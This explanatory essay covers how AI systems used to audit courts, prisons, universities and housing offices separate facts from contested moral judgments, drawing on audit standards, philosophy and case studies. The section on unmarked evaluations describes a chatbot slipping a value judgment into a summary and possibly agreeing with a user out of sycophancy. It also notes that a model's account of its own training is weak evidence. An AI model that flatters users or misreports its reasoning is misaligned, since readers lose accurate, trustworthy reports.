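# How AI systems should handle contested moral judgments when auditing human institutions

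## What AI systems are asked to judge about institutions

Lawyers, government agencies, researchers and human rights groups now use artificial intelligence (AI) to examine how institutions behave, including court systems, police forces, universities, ministries and whole states. This is the reverse of the usual AI audit, in which people inspect an AI system. The AI system they use is often a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and replies to written instructions, called prompts. Some users only ask it to find a document or summarise a file. Others ask it which prison sentences were excessive, which applicants a university treated unfairly, or which governments are oppressive.

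Questions of the latter sort combine two issues, what an institution did and whether that was wrong. Good records can settle the first, but people who agree about every record can still disagree about the second. Government auditors regularly face such questions and have a standard way of separating the two issues.

### The parts of an audit finding

Auditors answer questions about an organisation by collecting evidence and comparing it with a standard. In the United States, government auditors follow the Government Auditing Standards, or "Yellow Book", maintained by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The 2007 edition's chapter *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits* describes an audit's objectives as questions that auditors answer with evidence "obtained and assessed against criteria". The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards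 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits (assessments of how well a programme works) that began on or after December 15, 2025.

Auditors report their results as findings. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson for government auditors, divides the classic finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect. Louisiana Legislative Auditor's *Writing Findings* turns these elements into plain questions, which an invented audit of a city housing office can illustrate:

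| Element | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Why is the condition a problem? | A city ordinance requires an answer to heating complaints within 10 days. |
| Condition | What happened? | Inspectors took 40 days on average. |
| Cause | Why does the condition exist? | The office left half of its inspector posts empty. |
| Effect | What has happened, or could happen, as a result? | About 300 households spent a winter month without heat. |

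Without criteria, an auditor can report that inspectors took 40 days but not whether that is too long. Graduate School USA calls a finding "descriptive" if it contains only the condition (what the auditor found) and "normative" if it compares the condition with criteria.

Auditors have some freedom in choosing criteria. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* lets them use a programme's own stated goals or develop further criteria themselves. They have less freedom with evidence, because GAO's *Requirements* calls for enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable.

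### Descriptive, normative and contested claims

A descriptive claim is a statement about what happened or is the case, such as "Inspectors took 40 days on average." Evidence can support or refute it. A normative claim, also called an evaluative claim, is a judgment that something is right, wrong, just or unjust, or that someone ought to do something. "The office wronged its tenants" is an example.

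The claim "The office broke the ordinance" is hard to classify. An auditor would call it a normative finding because it compares a condition with criteria. But once everyone accepts the ordinance as the standard, the complaint records are enough to determine whether the office met it, though not whether 10 days was the right limit or the ordinance was fair.

A contested judgment is a normative claim on which informed people disagree even when they agree about the facts. Suppose the housing records also show that tenants in the north of the city wait 55 days and tenants in the south wait 25, because the office sends inspectors first to the largest buildings, which are in the south. The ordinance does not specify the order of visits. One reader of the file calls this unjust because two families with the same broken boiler should wait equally long. Another calls it fair because it restores heat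 to the most people soonest. More complaint records would not resolve their disagreement. GAO's test of the knowledgeable person works well for the waiting times but not for the charge of injustice, because knowledgeable people disagree about it.

Some users ask an AI system to find records about an institution, some ask it to apply a standard they provide, and some ask it to judge the institution by a standard the system must supply itself. Each task involves more moral judgment than the one before.

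### Finding records

Much of the AI in transitional justice finds and connects documents. Transitional justice is the set of measures, such as trials, truth commissions, reparations and memorials, that a society uses to deal with mass abuses after a war or dictatorship. Impunity Watch (2025), a human rights organisation, mapped more than 40 technology initiatives in this field on four continents and found that the field has no shared ethical standards. Impunity Watch's overview *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice* lists the main uses as processing, organising, mapping and analysing data.

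Mexico has one of the largest needs for help finding missing people, with more than 132,000 on its national register. *Rebuilding faces and identifying tattoos, AI joins the search for the missing*, a 2026 CNN report by Esquivel, describes three tools from Lab-Co, a Mexican non-governmental organisation. IdentIA searches photographs of tattoos on unidentified bodies for matches to a typed description or another photograph. ContextIA answers questions about investigation files with direct quotations and page references. The third tool matches names that different databases spell differently, and Lab-Co has applied it to identified bodies that no family has claimed. The intended users are prosecutors' offices, search commissions and forensic services. Axios' *Mexico developing AI to find its missing* (2022) describes Angelus, a program that Mexico's National Search Commission was then developing.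 Angelus uses case files, testimonies and press clippings to draw diagrams that link missing people, perpetrators and places.

In Chile, a team of computer scientists, historians and linguists links scattered records of abuses under the dictatorship. NuestramemorIA's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Chile's Historical Memory* lists more than 12,000 documents reviewed in the project's initial phase and more than 30 positive identifications through facial recognition. The United Nations' investigative mechanism for Myanmar uses AI to process over 28 million items of evidence, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar*.

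There is a right answer to whether a tattoo belongs to a particular missing man, and his mother, the prosecutor and an accused officer all have reason to accept it. ContextIA gives page references so that a user can check an answer against the file. Searching property deeds for racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from a house, is also a factual task.

Values still affect this work, though less. A search tool returns only what somebody recorded and kept. In *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI*, Forgione and Mahadinah (2026) write that the obstacles to an accurate memory of atrocities include limited access to archives and the risk that dominant narratives overshadow marginalised voices. The label "perpetrator" in a diagram is itself an accusation. How much the tools achieve is also uncertain. In *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI*, Bouchebel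 (2026) writes that AI in transitional justice still seems to raise more questions than it provides effective results and support for victims.

### Applying a given standard

Redo.io, a Californian non-profit, looks for prison sentences that deserve review. It built one of its tools for Stanford Law School's *Three Strikes Project*, a clinic whose clients are mostly serving life sentences for minor crimes under California's "three strikes" law. That law imposed life terms for almost any crime on people with two earlier serious or violent convictions. A 2018 California law lets district attorneys review old cases and recommend shorter sentences, and they need a way to choose which prisoners' cases to review.

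According to its readme, Redo.io's *resentencing-data-initiative* uses prisoners' current offences, past offences, birth dates and sentence lengths, but not their race or gender. It applies fixed rules, based on criteria from district attorneys' offices, to list people eligible for resentencing. Attorneys review the list and courts decide the cases. The program doesn't predict or weigh anything, so the moral judgment in the list belongs to the people who wrote the criteria.

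Redo.io promises more on its home page, *AI-Powered Resentencing*: "Find unjust prison sentences in seconds". It offers models that identify excessive sentences for non-serious offences, and it recommends those cases to public defenders and district attorneys. But a prisoner can meet all of a county's eligibility criteria and still have a sentence that many informed people think is fair. Someone who meets none of them may have suffered a worse wrong.

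Another Redo.io tool tests for racial bias, and in this one a language model writes part of the result. Komarla (2026), the founder of Redo.io, explains the legal background in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required a defendant to show intentional bias in the individual case. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejected that rule for the state's own courts and let defendants rely on statistics, such as evidence that a county's courts gave them heavier sentences than people in similar cases. A claim based on the same statistics, without proof of intent, could therefore fail under *McCleskey* and succeed under the California act. The legislature took a side in a contested judgment, and the tool uses the resulting standard.

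The data cover about 95,000 people in California's prisons. An attorney picks a county, an offence, a sentencing outcome and two ethnic groups, and can exclude people with certain prior convictions. Ordinary code then counts how many people in each group received the outcome. If *a* people in one group received it and *b* did not, and *c* and *d* are the matching counts in the comparison group, then

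relative risk = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

odds ratio = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*)

For both the relative risk and the odds ratio, a value of 1 means no difference between the groups, but the two measures can differ widely on the same counts. If 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in the other received a long sentence, the relative risk is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25, so a lawyer who describes the odds ratio as "more than twice as likely" would mislead the court. A third statistic, the chi-square test, checks whether chance alone could easily produce the gap. The model, GPT-5-mini, receives the results and writes an evidence report, which attorneys are supposed to review before they file it.

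Komarla had people with university training in statistics and GPT-5-mini itself score 30 such reports from 0 to 1. The people's scores averaged 0.76 and the model's averaged 0.71. The reports scored lowest, from 0.49 to 0.61, on explaining how small or lopsided samples affect a result. Both sets of judges gave full marks for attributing disparities to systemic factors rather than inherent criminal behaviour. The prompt instructs the model to make this attribution, so the perfect score measures whether the model followed the instruction. Komarla has a good reason for the instruction, since a report that hinted at inborn criminality would be unfounded and harmful. But the disparities might also come from differences between cases that the data leave out, such as the severity of the offence, and she warns of omitted variables in her discussion of limitations.

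One of the sample reports shows how easily a statistical comparison can turn into a judgment about who is worse off. It compares White and Hispanic prisoners on the outcome "DSL", which stands for California's determinate sentencing law, under which a court sets a fixed term. White prisoners were 0.69 times as likely as Hispanic prisoners to have such a sentence, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.566 to 0.857. The model concluded that the disparity "disfavors Hispanic individuals". But the other sentence types in the database are second-strike, third-strike and life terms, and a fixed term is often lighter than those, so the report may have the direction of the disadvantage backwards. The statistics alone can't establish which group is worse off. Checking the six things the scoring rules cover would not catch this mistake.

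The Act also leaves open which prisoners count as similar. Redo.io lets attorneys quickly rerun an analysis under different definitions, partly to answer objections from judges and prosecutors. The same feature would let an advocate try definitions until one produced a significant gap. An opponent can challenge the choice in court, but someone who sees the final figure in a news story can't, unless the reporter says how many definitions the attorney tried. So far, courts have been a demanding check on these claims. A state committee that Komarla cites found only three cases in which a trial court reached the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing, and in two of them the court rejected the expert's methodology.

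The US Justice Department may soon use AI on a similar question from another political direction. In November 2026 Harmeet Dhillon, who had just announced her resignation as head of its Civil Rights Division, told an audience at Harvard Law School that staff were exploring the use of AI to analyze university admissions data. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that statisticians have traditionally done this work, and that Dhillon did not specify which tools the department was considering or how it would use them. The input would be the data that dozens of universities now send every quarter; Dhillon said she had opened more than 100 investigations. What the AI would produce is unknown, but government lawyers would act on it, and their actions would affect universities that fear for their federal funding. Universities can resist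 the department's demands. On November 2 a federal judge dismissed its suit for Harvard's admissions records on procedural grounds.

The standard in these investigations is civil rights law as it stands since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions. The Trump administration and advocates for prisoners have very different goals, but both look for unequal treatment by race among similar people, so both must first decide who counts as similar. Someone who would trust a model to make that decision about only one group, prisoners or applicants, is probably judging the political cause rather than the model.

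### Judging by a standard the model supplies itself

Suppose a user uploads the housing office's files and asks only, "Did this office treat its tenants unjustly?" The ordinance does not settle the question about north and south. The model has to choose a standard, such as equal waits or providing the most heat soonest, and its answer can leave that choice unstated. The choice may depend on the model's training, the phrasing of the question, or what else is in the files.

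Human auditors also develop their own criteria, as GAO allows, but the four-part finding states those criteria separately, so the housing office can read them and object. A one-word verdict such as "unjust" leaves the criteria out, so the office can dispute only the 40 days until someone asks the model to explain the verdict.

In practice, applying a given standard is hard to separate from deciding what it means. A user may supply a term without defining it, as can happen when models rate countries for oppression or democracy, or screen US humanities grants for termination. The model then has to decide what the term means. Statutes can also leave terms unclear. The Racial Justice Act requires a "significant difference", and Komarla notes that courts are still working out how large a difference has to be. The model behind the sample report partly answered that question itself when it wrote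 "moderate in magnitude and warrants further scrutiny".

### Where a value judgment can enter

A value judgment can enter an audit of the housing office as early as the description, when someone writes that inspectors "neglected" the north rather than that they arrived there later. Choosing a standard, such as equal waits or the most households served, requires another value judgment. If the city wants a score, someone has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4 on a scale of unfairness. Value judgments can also enter through elicitation, the way the user gets a judgment from the model, which includes the wording and order of the questions, the surrounding context, and the number of times the user asks. The model may add that it is 90% confident, although there is no agreed answer to check that figure against. A council member may then treat the output as an expert's finding, regardless of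 what produced it. Someone also has to choose whether the conclusion says "the office was unjust" or "by the standard of equal waits, the office treated its northern tenants unjustly".

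## Separating what happened from whether it was wrong

In the invented housing audit, northern tenants waited longer for an inspector than southern tenants did, but the complaint records alone can't show that this was unjust. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem in 1740 in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual short version, that you can't deduce an "ought" from an "is".

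Someone can accept both waiting times and still deny, without contradicting themselves, that the office did wrong, so the argument is not deductively valid. To make it valid, the auditor has to add that the complaints were equally urgent and that people with equally urgent complaints should wait equally long. The auditor can check the first premise against records, but the second is a value judgment and belongs under criteria in the audit finding.

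Facts can support a value judgment without proving it. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that evidence can likewise support a scientific theory without logically entailing it. If the records showed that several northern tenants were hospitalized with hypothermia, someone who had defended the office's order of visits might reasonably change their mind.

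### Words that describe and evaluate at once

People often take Hume's step from "is" to "ought" within a single word. Someone who says "the office neglected the north" reports late visits and also blames the office for them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called such ideas thick concepts in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams held that they are "guided by the world", because the facts determine whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because they typically indicate a reason to act. "Cruel" and "oppression" are thick, whereas "wrong" is thin because it condemns an act but barely describes it.

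Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, thought analysis could separate them, so that "neglected" might mean "visited later than others" plus disapproval. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected this in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), arguing that facts and values are entangled. In a passage that the Mises Review quotes, he says that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. The same problem arises with "neglected". "Visited later than others" also covers a delay that happened because an office's only van broke down. "Visited later without a good reason" comes closer, but "good reason" is another evaluation.

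Putnam's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He attacks an inflated dichotomy between descriptive and evaluative sentences, not the distinction between them, as the essay review *The Last Collapse?* (2022) explains. "Inspectors took 40 days" still differs from "The office neglected its tenants", even if "neglected" has no purely factual core. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016) treats how such terms combine description and evaluation as an open question, so an auditing method should work whichever answer is right.

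### Mixed claims

The same difficulty affects statistics. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its terms depends on a value judgment. Mixed claims are usually about a cause or a correlation. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can test this with surveys, but they first have to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, life satisfaction, or something closer to flourishing. "Understaffing made the housing service less fair" is also a mixed claim, because testing it requires a definition of fairness.

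The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to use value standards without endorsing them. Alexandrova states his proposal as a conditional, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it." A conditional verdict works the same way by tying a judgment to a named standard ("by the standard of equal waits, this was unjust"). Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose the standards, because researchers can't test every one that people have held. Handing the choice to philosophers would waste what researchers have learned about values from studying facts. Developmental psychologists, for instance, came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how institutional care affected orphans. Auditors can still use conditional verdicts, and they often have an ordinance or contract that specifies which standard to apply first.

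Alexandrova worries that researchers will impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or will adopt one without noticing. She advises them to state the value judgment behind each measure and check whether the finding holds under rival judgments. If it doesn't, researchers should include the people affected in deliberation about which judgment to use. She admits that such deliberation is expensive and may not be worthwhile.

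Checking whether rival standards agree takes less work, and sometimes it is enough. Suppose the housing office's empty posts widened the gap in waits between north and south and also cut the number of homes that got their heat back within a week. Understaffing then made the service less fair both by the standard of equal waits and by the standard of restoring the most heat soonest, and the auditor can say so without choosing between them. If the gap had instead narrowed because everyone now waited two months, the service would be fairer by the first standard and less fair by the second. Measures of well-being can diverge in the same way. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in a 2010 paper, cited by Alexandrova, that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

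### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

The facts are unusually well established in one real case, a search of old property deeds in California. In 2021 the state ordered its counties to find and strike out racial covenants. Santa Clara County had more than 24 million property records. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun et al., 2025) describes how researchers from Stanford and Princeton worked with the county to search 5.2 million pages. A typical clause, from 1940, reads "No persons not of the Caucasian Race shall be allowed to occupy" the property, with an exception for servants.

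Software turned the scanned pages into text. A language model then checked each page for a racial covenant and copied out any clause it found, and another program marked the clause on the page image. A second model extracted references to old subdivision maps, which the team matched with the county surveyor's records to locate each property. County staff reviewed the results, and the county's lawyers had to approve every redaction. The county keeps an unredacted copy of each deed.

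The team built the detector by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 80% of the 3,801 hand-labelled pages. They tested it on the remaining 739 pages, after removing duplicates, and compared it with a keyword search and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged pages that contain a covenant, and recall is the share of covenant pages that the method finds.

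| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on labelled deeds | 100% | 99.4% |

Running the trained model over the whole collection took six days and cost $258. The team estimated that the same work would have cost $13,634 with GPT-3.5 and about $1.4 million with a human reader, who would have needed almost ten years. The $258 covers only computing, not the labelling or the lawyers' time.

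The perfect precision did not hold in the full archive. About 7 in 10 test pages contained a covenant, but fewer than 2 in 1,000 archive pages did, which gave the model far more chances to raise a false alarm. The archive also contained language that was absent from the training data. Some deeds from the 1970s had "fair housing" clauses that banned racial discrimination, and the model flagged them as racial covenants. The team therefore dropped results with model confidence below 75%, along with any clause that included the words "fair housing". They then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining flagged deeds and found two errors, which puts precision at about 99% (95% confidence interval 96.4% to 99.7%).

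A check of flagged deeds can't reveal the covenants the model missed. The recall figure comes from the test pages, and the team had chosen many of the labelled pages by searching for words such as "Mongolian" and "Asiatic", so covenants in unusual language are probably underrepresented among them. Finding some covenants takes legal interpretation as well as reading. Surani and colleagues mention a Detroit covenant that excluded anyone who "would be injurious to the locality", which Michigan's Supreme Court accepted in 1927 as barring Black buyers.

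### Four sentences about the same deeds

An AI system that reported on this archive could write any of these sentences, each with more moral content than the one before:

1. About 7,500 deeds in the county contain a racial covenant.
2. Courts could enforce these covenants at the time.
3. The covenants were unjust.
4. The county owes redress for them.

The evidence for the count is the search, the check of 200 deeds and the work of the county's lawyers, who have confirmed more than 4,500 of the covenants. But the count still depends on whether the unit is deeds or properties, because one deed can cover a whole neighbourhood. The team found 412 such deeds, which together covered 18,871 lots. After adding smaller covenants and removing duplicates, they counted 24,522 lots, compared with 92,315 homes in the 1950 census. A writer can make the practice look rarer or more common by choosing between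 "7,500 deeds" and "one in four properties", though both describe the same archive.

Whether a covenant was enforceable is a separate question from whether it was just, and the answer depends on the deed's date and on the law. In 1917 the US Supreme Court struck down racial zoning by governments, and private covenants spread as a substitute. The Court's 1926 decision in *Corrigan v. Buckley* treated covenants as private agreements to which the Constitution did not apply. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) it held them unenforceable, and the Fair Housing Act made them illegal in 1968. The county's covenants date from 1907 to 1974, so the sentence calling them enforceable is defensible for a deed from 1930 and false for one from 1955. State property law could add further limits. A San Jose cemetery is harder to classify. The city owned the land in 1925, when the first burial deeds reserved for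 white people appeared there, so it is doubtful that these were purely private agreements.

Calling the covenants unjust requires a moral premise, such as that nobody may shut people out of a home because of their race. Few informed people today would reject that premise, so the claim is normative but hardly contested. Legal history can't replace the premise, since a covenant from 1930 was both enforceable and unjust. An auditor could instead argue that the covenants were unjust because they harmed families by keeping them from building wealth. That argument would depend more on evidence, and scholars still debate how lasting the effects were.

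Informed people disagree much more about redress. Private developers wrote many of the covenants, with ten of them responsible for about a third, and the Federal Housing Administration encouraged the practice through its rules for insuring mortgages. The county recorded the deeds. Whether it owes anything depends on whether recording the covenants made it complicit or the blame lies only with those who wrote them. A claim for redress also has to assume that an institution remains morally responsible after the officials involved have died, and it needs some way to identify the people whom the covenants kept out. Even striking out the clauses has critics. The legal scholar Carol Rose compares mass redaction to Stalin deleting a rival from the record, and Surani and colleagues reply that the county keeps the originals.

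The 99% precision applies only to the flagged deeds. If a model wrote all four sentences in the same confident tone, a reader could easily assume that figure also applied to the claim about redress.

### Factual labels and harsher verdicts

An institution might hope to avoid value judgments by having a model detect facts and letting a fixed rule turn them into verdicts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this produces the verdicts people would reach themselves. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features. The dog rule, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, aggressive or badly groomed, according to the University of Toronto.

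Crowdworkers in one group saw a picture or a comment, but not the rule, and said whether each of three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any of them. Workers in another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each of the four settings had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged each item.

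The two procedures should logically give the same result, but the factual labels produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, rising to 63% among meals on which the factual labellers disagreed. Telling the factual labellers what the labels were for, such as deciding whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, did not remove the gap.

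Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. That fits the results, although the experiment didn't measure motives. The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. Those trained on the factual labels wrongly reported more violations, and their accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or discarding at least half of the data.

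A system that labels emails "hostile" or force "excessive" as matters of fact, then applies a rule to those labels, could therefore find violations by institutions more often than people who applied the same rule directly. How much more often is uncertain, because the experiment used invented rules, crowdworkers and small classifiers rather than today's large language models, and its features, such as whether a dog was large, left room for opinion. Redo.io's eligibility list for resentencing uses recorded offences and dates, which leave much less room. The harsher verdict is also not always mistaken. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct, and the benefit of the doubt that seems right for a tenant with a large dog may be too generous to a ministry. Anyone who builds such a tool can at least disclose which kind of label it was trained on, and test it against direct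 human judgments of whether the rule was broken.

### Unmarked evaluations

AI systems also put value judgments into summaries when nobody asked for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published part of a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about health insurance regulation. Claude had described a stricter requirement for mental health coverage as a "value-add". The user objected that the requirement raises premiums for people who don't want such coverage, so calling it a "value-add" favored the people who benefit. Claude agreed that the judgment was its own and suggested the factual statement that the provision extends parity obligations to small-group coverage that federal law exempts.

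The correction is good because supporters and opponents of the regulation can both accept the new sentence. The rest of the reply deserves more caution. Claude's claim that its wording came from a literature that calls mandates "protections" and their absence a "gap" is plausible, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence about that training. The user had also made the same complaint before, and models tend to give the answer a user seems to want, a habit known as sycophancy. Part of the new description called the mandate "a compelled purchase" for some people, which is how an opponent might put it. Claude's proposed remedy, which doesn't depend on who is complaining, was to say who must do what, who pays and who receives, and to attribute any loaded term to a source or delete it.

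A study of models' internal workings suggests that deleting loaded words from a prompt won't stop a model from evaluating. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had five people confirm what kind of standard separated the better version from the worse one. The 227 pairs that passed this check covered morality, other norms such as prudence and etiquette, and plain descriptions. The models completed each phrase with and without the word "morally" at the end.

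The researchers first examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, they had identified ten heads that affected its moral answers. These heads contributed about as much to judgments about other norms. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on other normative pairs was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The models therefore seem to use shared components to judge a cruel act and a rude one.

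The researchers also studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that a separate program extracts, and selected those that seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts. Most of these features tracked the word "morally". When "is morally" followed a phrase about a harvest, they responded almost as strongly as they did to a moral phrase. Without the word, their response to moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level. But the models still evaluated the phrases. When a prompt contained only the phrase and "is", they leaned towards positive words for the better version in 94% to 97% of pairs.

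A monitor that used such features to check an audit summary for moral judgment would thus probably react to a quotation containing "morally" and miss "value-add". Liga and colleagues did not test such a monitor. They worked with short English phrases and next-word probabilities, not conversations or reports, and the extracted features captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. The models also had some information about which standard was at stake. Given five examples, they named the same standard as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time.

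### Whether anyone can separate facts from values

If nobody can state the factual meaning of "cruel", and people judge violations differently from the facts that define them, auditors may be unable to keep a promise to separate what happened from whether it was wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that splitting judgment into fact-finding and rule application can create a false promise of objectivity. Alexandrova likewise argues that value judgments recur throughout research, including in small practical decisions about measurement.

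An auditor can accept nearly all of this. Readers of an audit need to trace a verdict back to its premises, and those premises may contain value-laden words. Putnam's argument concerns what a word means in every case it might apply to, but an auditor has only one case to judge. She can write that the office neglected the north and give her grounds: visits there took 30 days longer, the director knew, and nothing changed for a year. Those grounds do not define neglect, but a reader can check them. The director might reply that he never opened the memo, or that an office with half its posts empty could not have done better.

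Some readers will accept every ground and still not see why they add up to neglect. The auditor then has to supply the missing premise, perhaps that an office must correct a known inequality within a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is evaluative too, and at some point she will run out of reasons. She can then say that the rest is her judgment.

Because the procedure affects the verdict, as the labelling experiment showed, the auditor should also record whether the model listed facts to which someone applied a rule, or gave a verdict first and reasons afterwards. Reasons given afterwards can still be useful. Justices of the US Supreme Court vote on a case before one of them writes the opinion, and lawyers can then attack its reasoning. A model's stated reasons, however, may have played no part in its verdict, so they help a reader decide whether the verdict is defensible, but they don't show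 how the model reached it.

Small decisions are harder to trace because there are so many of them. The covenant search alone involved a confidence threshold, a filter for "fair housing" and a method for counting lots. Few people would read a complete list of such choices for a large audit, so the auditor can instead rerun the analysis with other reasonable choices and report those that change the findings. In Santa Clara, these would include the choice between counting deeds and counting lots.

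## Choosing a standard when people disagree about it

In the invented housing audit, whether the office treated its northern tenants fairly depends on whether the standard is equal waits or providing the most heat soonest. National audit offices have dealt with disputed standards for decades, and their rules solve part of the problem.

### What public auditors' rules settle

GAO and its counterparts in other countries belong to the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which publishes common standards. According to INTOSAI's *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019), criteria should have five attributes. For each attribute, the last column gives an invented housing-office criterion that lacks it.

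| Attribute | Meaning | Criterion that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Helps answer the audit question and helps readers decide | Inspectors should wear uniforms. |
| Understandable | Clear, without widely different readings | Inspectors should act suitably. |
| Complete | Omits no important factor | Inspectors should visit within 10 days, whether or not the heat comes back on. |
| Reliable | Leads another auditor to a similar conclusion in the same circumstances | Visits should feel prompt. |
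| Objective | Free from bias by the auditor or the audited body | Waits should not exceed 40 days, a limit the director chose because the office already meets it. |

The auditor sets the criteria but must discuss them with the audited body, preferably while planning the audit. If the two sides disagree, the INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026) suggests asking outside experts to help reconcile them. If they still disagree, the auditor may keep her criteria and explain them in the report. The handbook also warns that organisations sometimes set their own standards too low so they can meet them.

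These rules exclude vague and self-serving standards, and they settle who has the final say. They don't determine whether to use equal waits or the most heat soonest, because both standards can have all five attributes. For example, auditors who use the same standard will agree with each other, whichever of the two it is. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) comes closest to offering a way to choose, by explaining objectivity as neutrality, general acceptance and comparability with the criteria of similar audits. Requiring general acceptance rules out an eccentric standard, but it is little help when the informed public is evenly split between two.

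Audit offices avoid many such disputes by taking a policy's aims as given and checking whether the programme achieved them. In many countries, their mandate does not extend to judging whether the aims are good. Some offices do examine equity, including equal access to services and differences between regions. Where equity is an explicit goal of the policy, they can treat it as a question of effectiveness. If the city council had promised equal service in every district, an auditor could hold the housing office to that promise. Without such a promise, many auditors would leave the order of visits to the council.

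A chatbot has no such mandate, and a journalist can ask it whether the office's priorities were just. It also won't discuss its criteria with the office first, but the person running the audit can write them down and send them to the office before the model reads any files. This takes little effort, and the main reason not to do it is the risk that the institution would destroy evidence. If the audit concerns a ministry that closed in 1950, there may be nobody left to consult.

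### Whose standard to borrow

An auditor who doesn't want to impose her own values can borrow someone else's standard. The law in force at the time is an obvious choice because officials could have known it and followed it. But sometimes that law is what is being audited. The covenants in Santa Clara County were enforceable in 1930. Americans who hid runaway slaves in the 1850s broke the Fugitive Slave Act, so an audit by the law of the time would list them as violators, but not the marshals who hunted the slaves.

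Using present law as the standard avoids that result, and courts have often worked out what the law means. But it holds past officials to rules they couldn't have known about. The law also differs from place to place, so a claim based on the same sentencing statistics can fail in federal court and succeed under California's Racial Justice Act.

An AI auditor can judge an institution by its own commitments, which the institution can hardly object to. A university that promised to protect unpopular speakers and then cancelled one has failed by this standard, whatever the speaker's politics. But a college that promised only to uphold its religious doctrine could cancel the same speaker and pass. The standard therefore favours institutions that promise little. It also gives no clear answer when an institution has made two promises that conflict, such as open debate and a campus where nobody feels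 demeaned.

The INTOSAI handbook lists expert opinion as a possible source of criteria and tells auditors to choose the experts transparently, with a suitable mix of perspectives and a check for conflicts of interest. Experts can say how cold a flat has to get before it endangers a baby, but they have less authority on whose flat an inspector should visit first. Similarly, an epidemiologist could estimate how many infections a school closure prevented during the Covid-19 pandemic, but couldn't tell from that training how much lost schooling the reduction was worth. Moral philosophers study such trade-offs, and they disagree too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, roughly a third supported each of three kinds of theory, based on consequences, duties and virtues. A consensus among experts can also be wrong. American psychiatrists, for example, officially classed homosexuality as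 a mental disorder until 1973.

The people affected by a decision often know things about it that nobody else does. But they can want different things, as the tenants in the north and the south do. In a resentencing case, the prisoner's family and the victim's family may both have a strong claim to be heard. An auditor's choice of which of them counts as "affected" often determines the outcome.

Deferring to public opinion has some democratic appeal, but opinion can change while the conduct stays the same. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. By that standard, state laws against such marriages were once acceptable and later became wrong. Polls are more useful for finding out whether a judgment is contested than for settling it.

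Human rights treaties are written down, and many governments with very different politics have accepted them. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the covenant protects freedom of expression in one article and requires states to prohibit some advocacy of hatred in the next. The United States joined with a reservation to that requirement. An auditor who uses the covenant to assess a hate speech law still has to decide how the two articles fit together. Treaties also mainly bind states, so they give an auditor little guidance on a private landlord or college.

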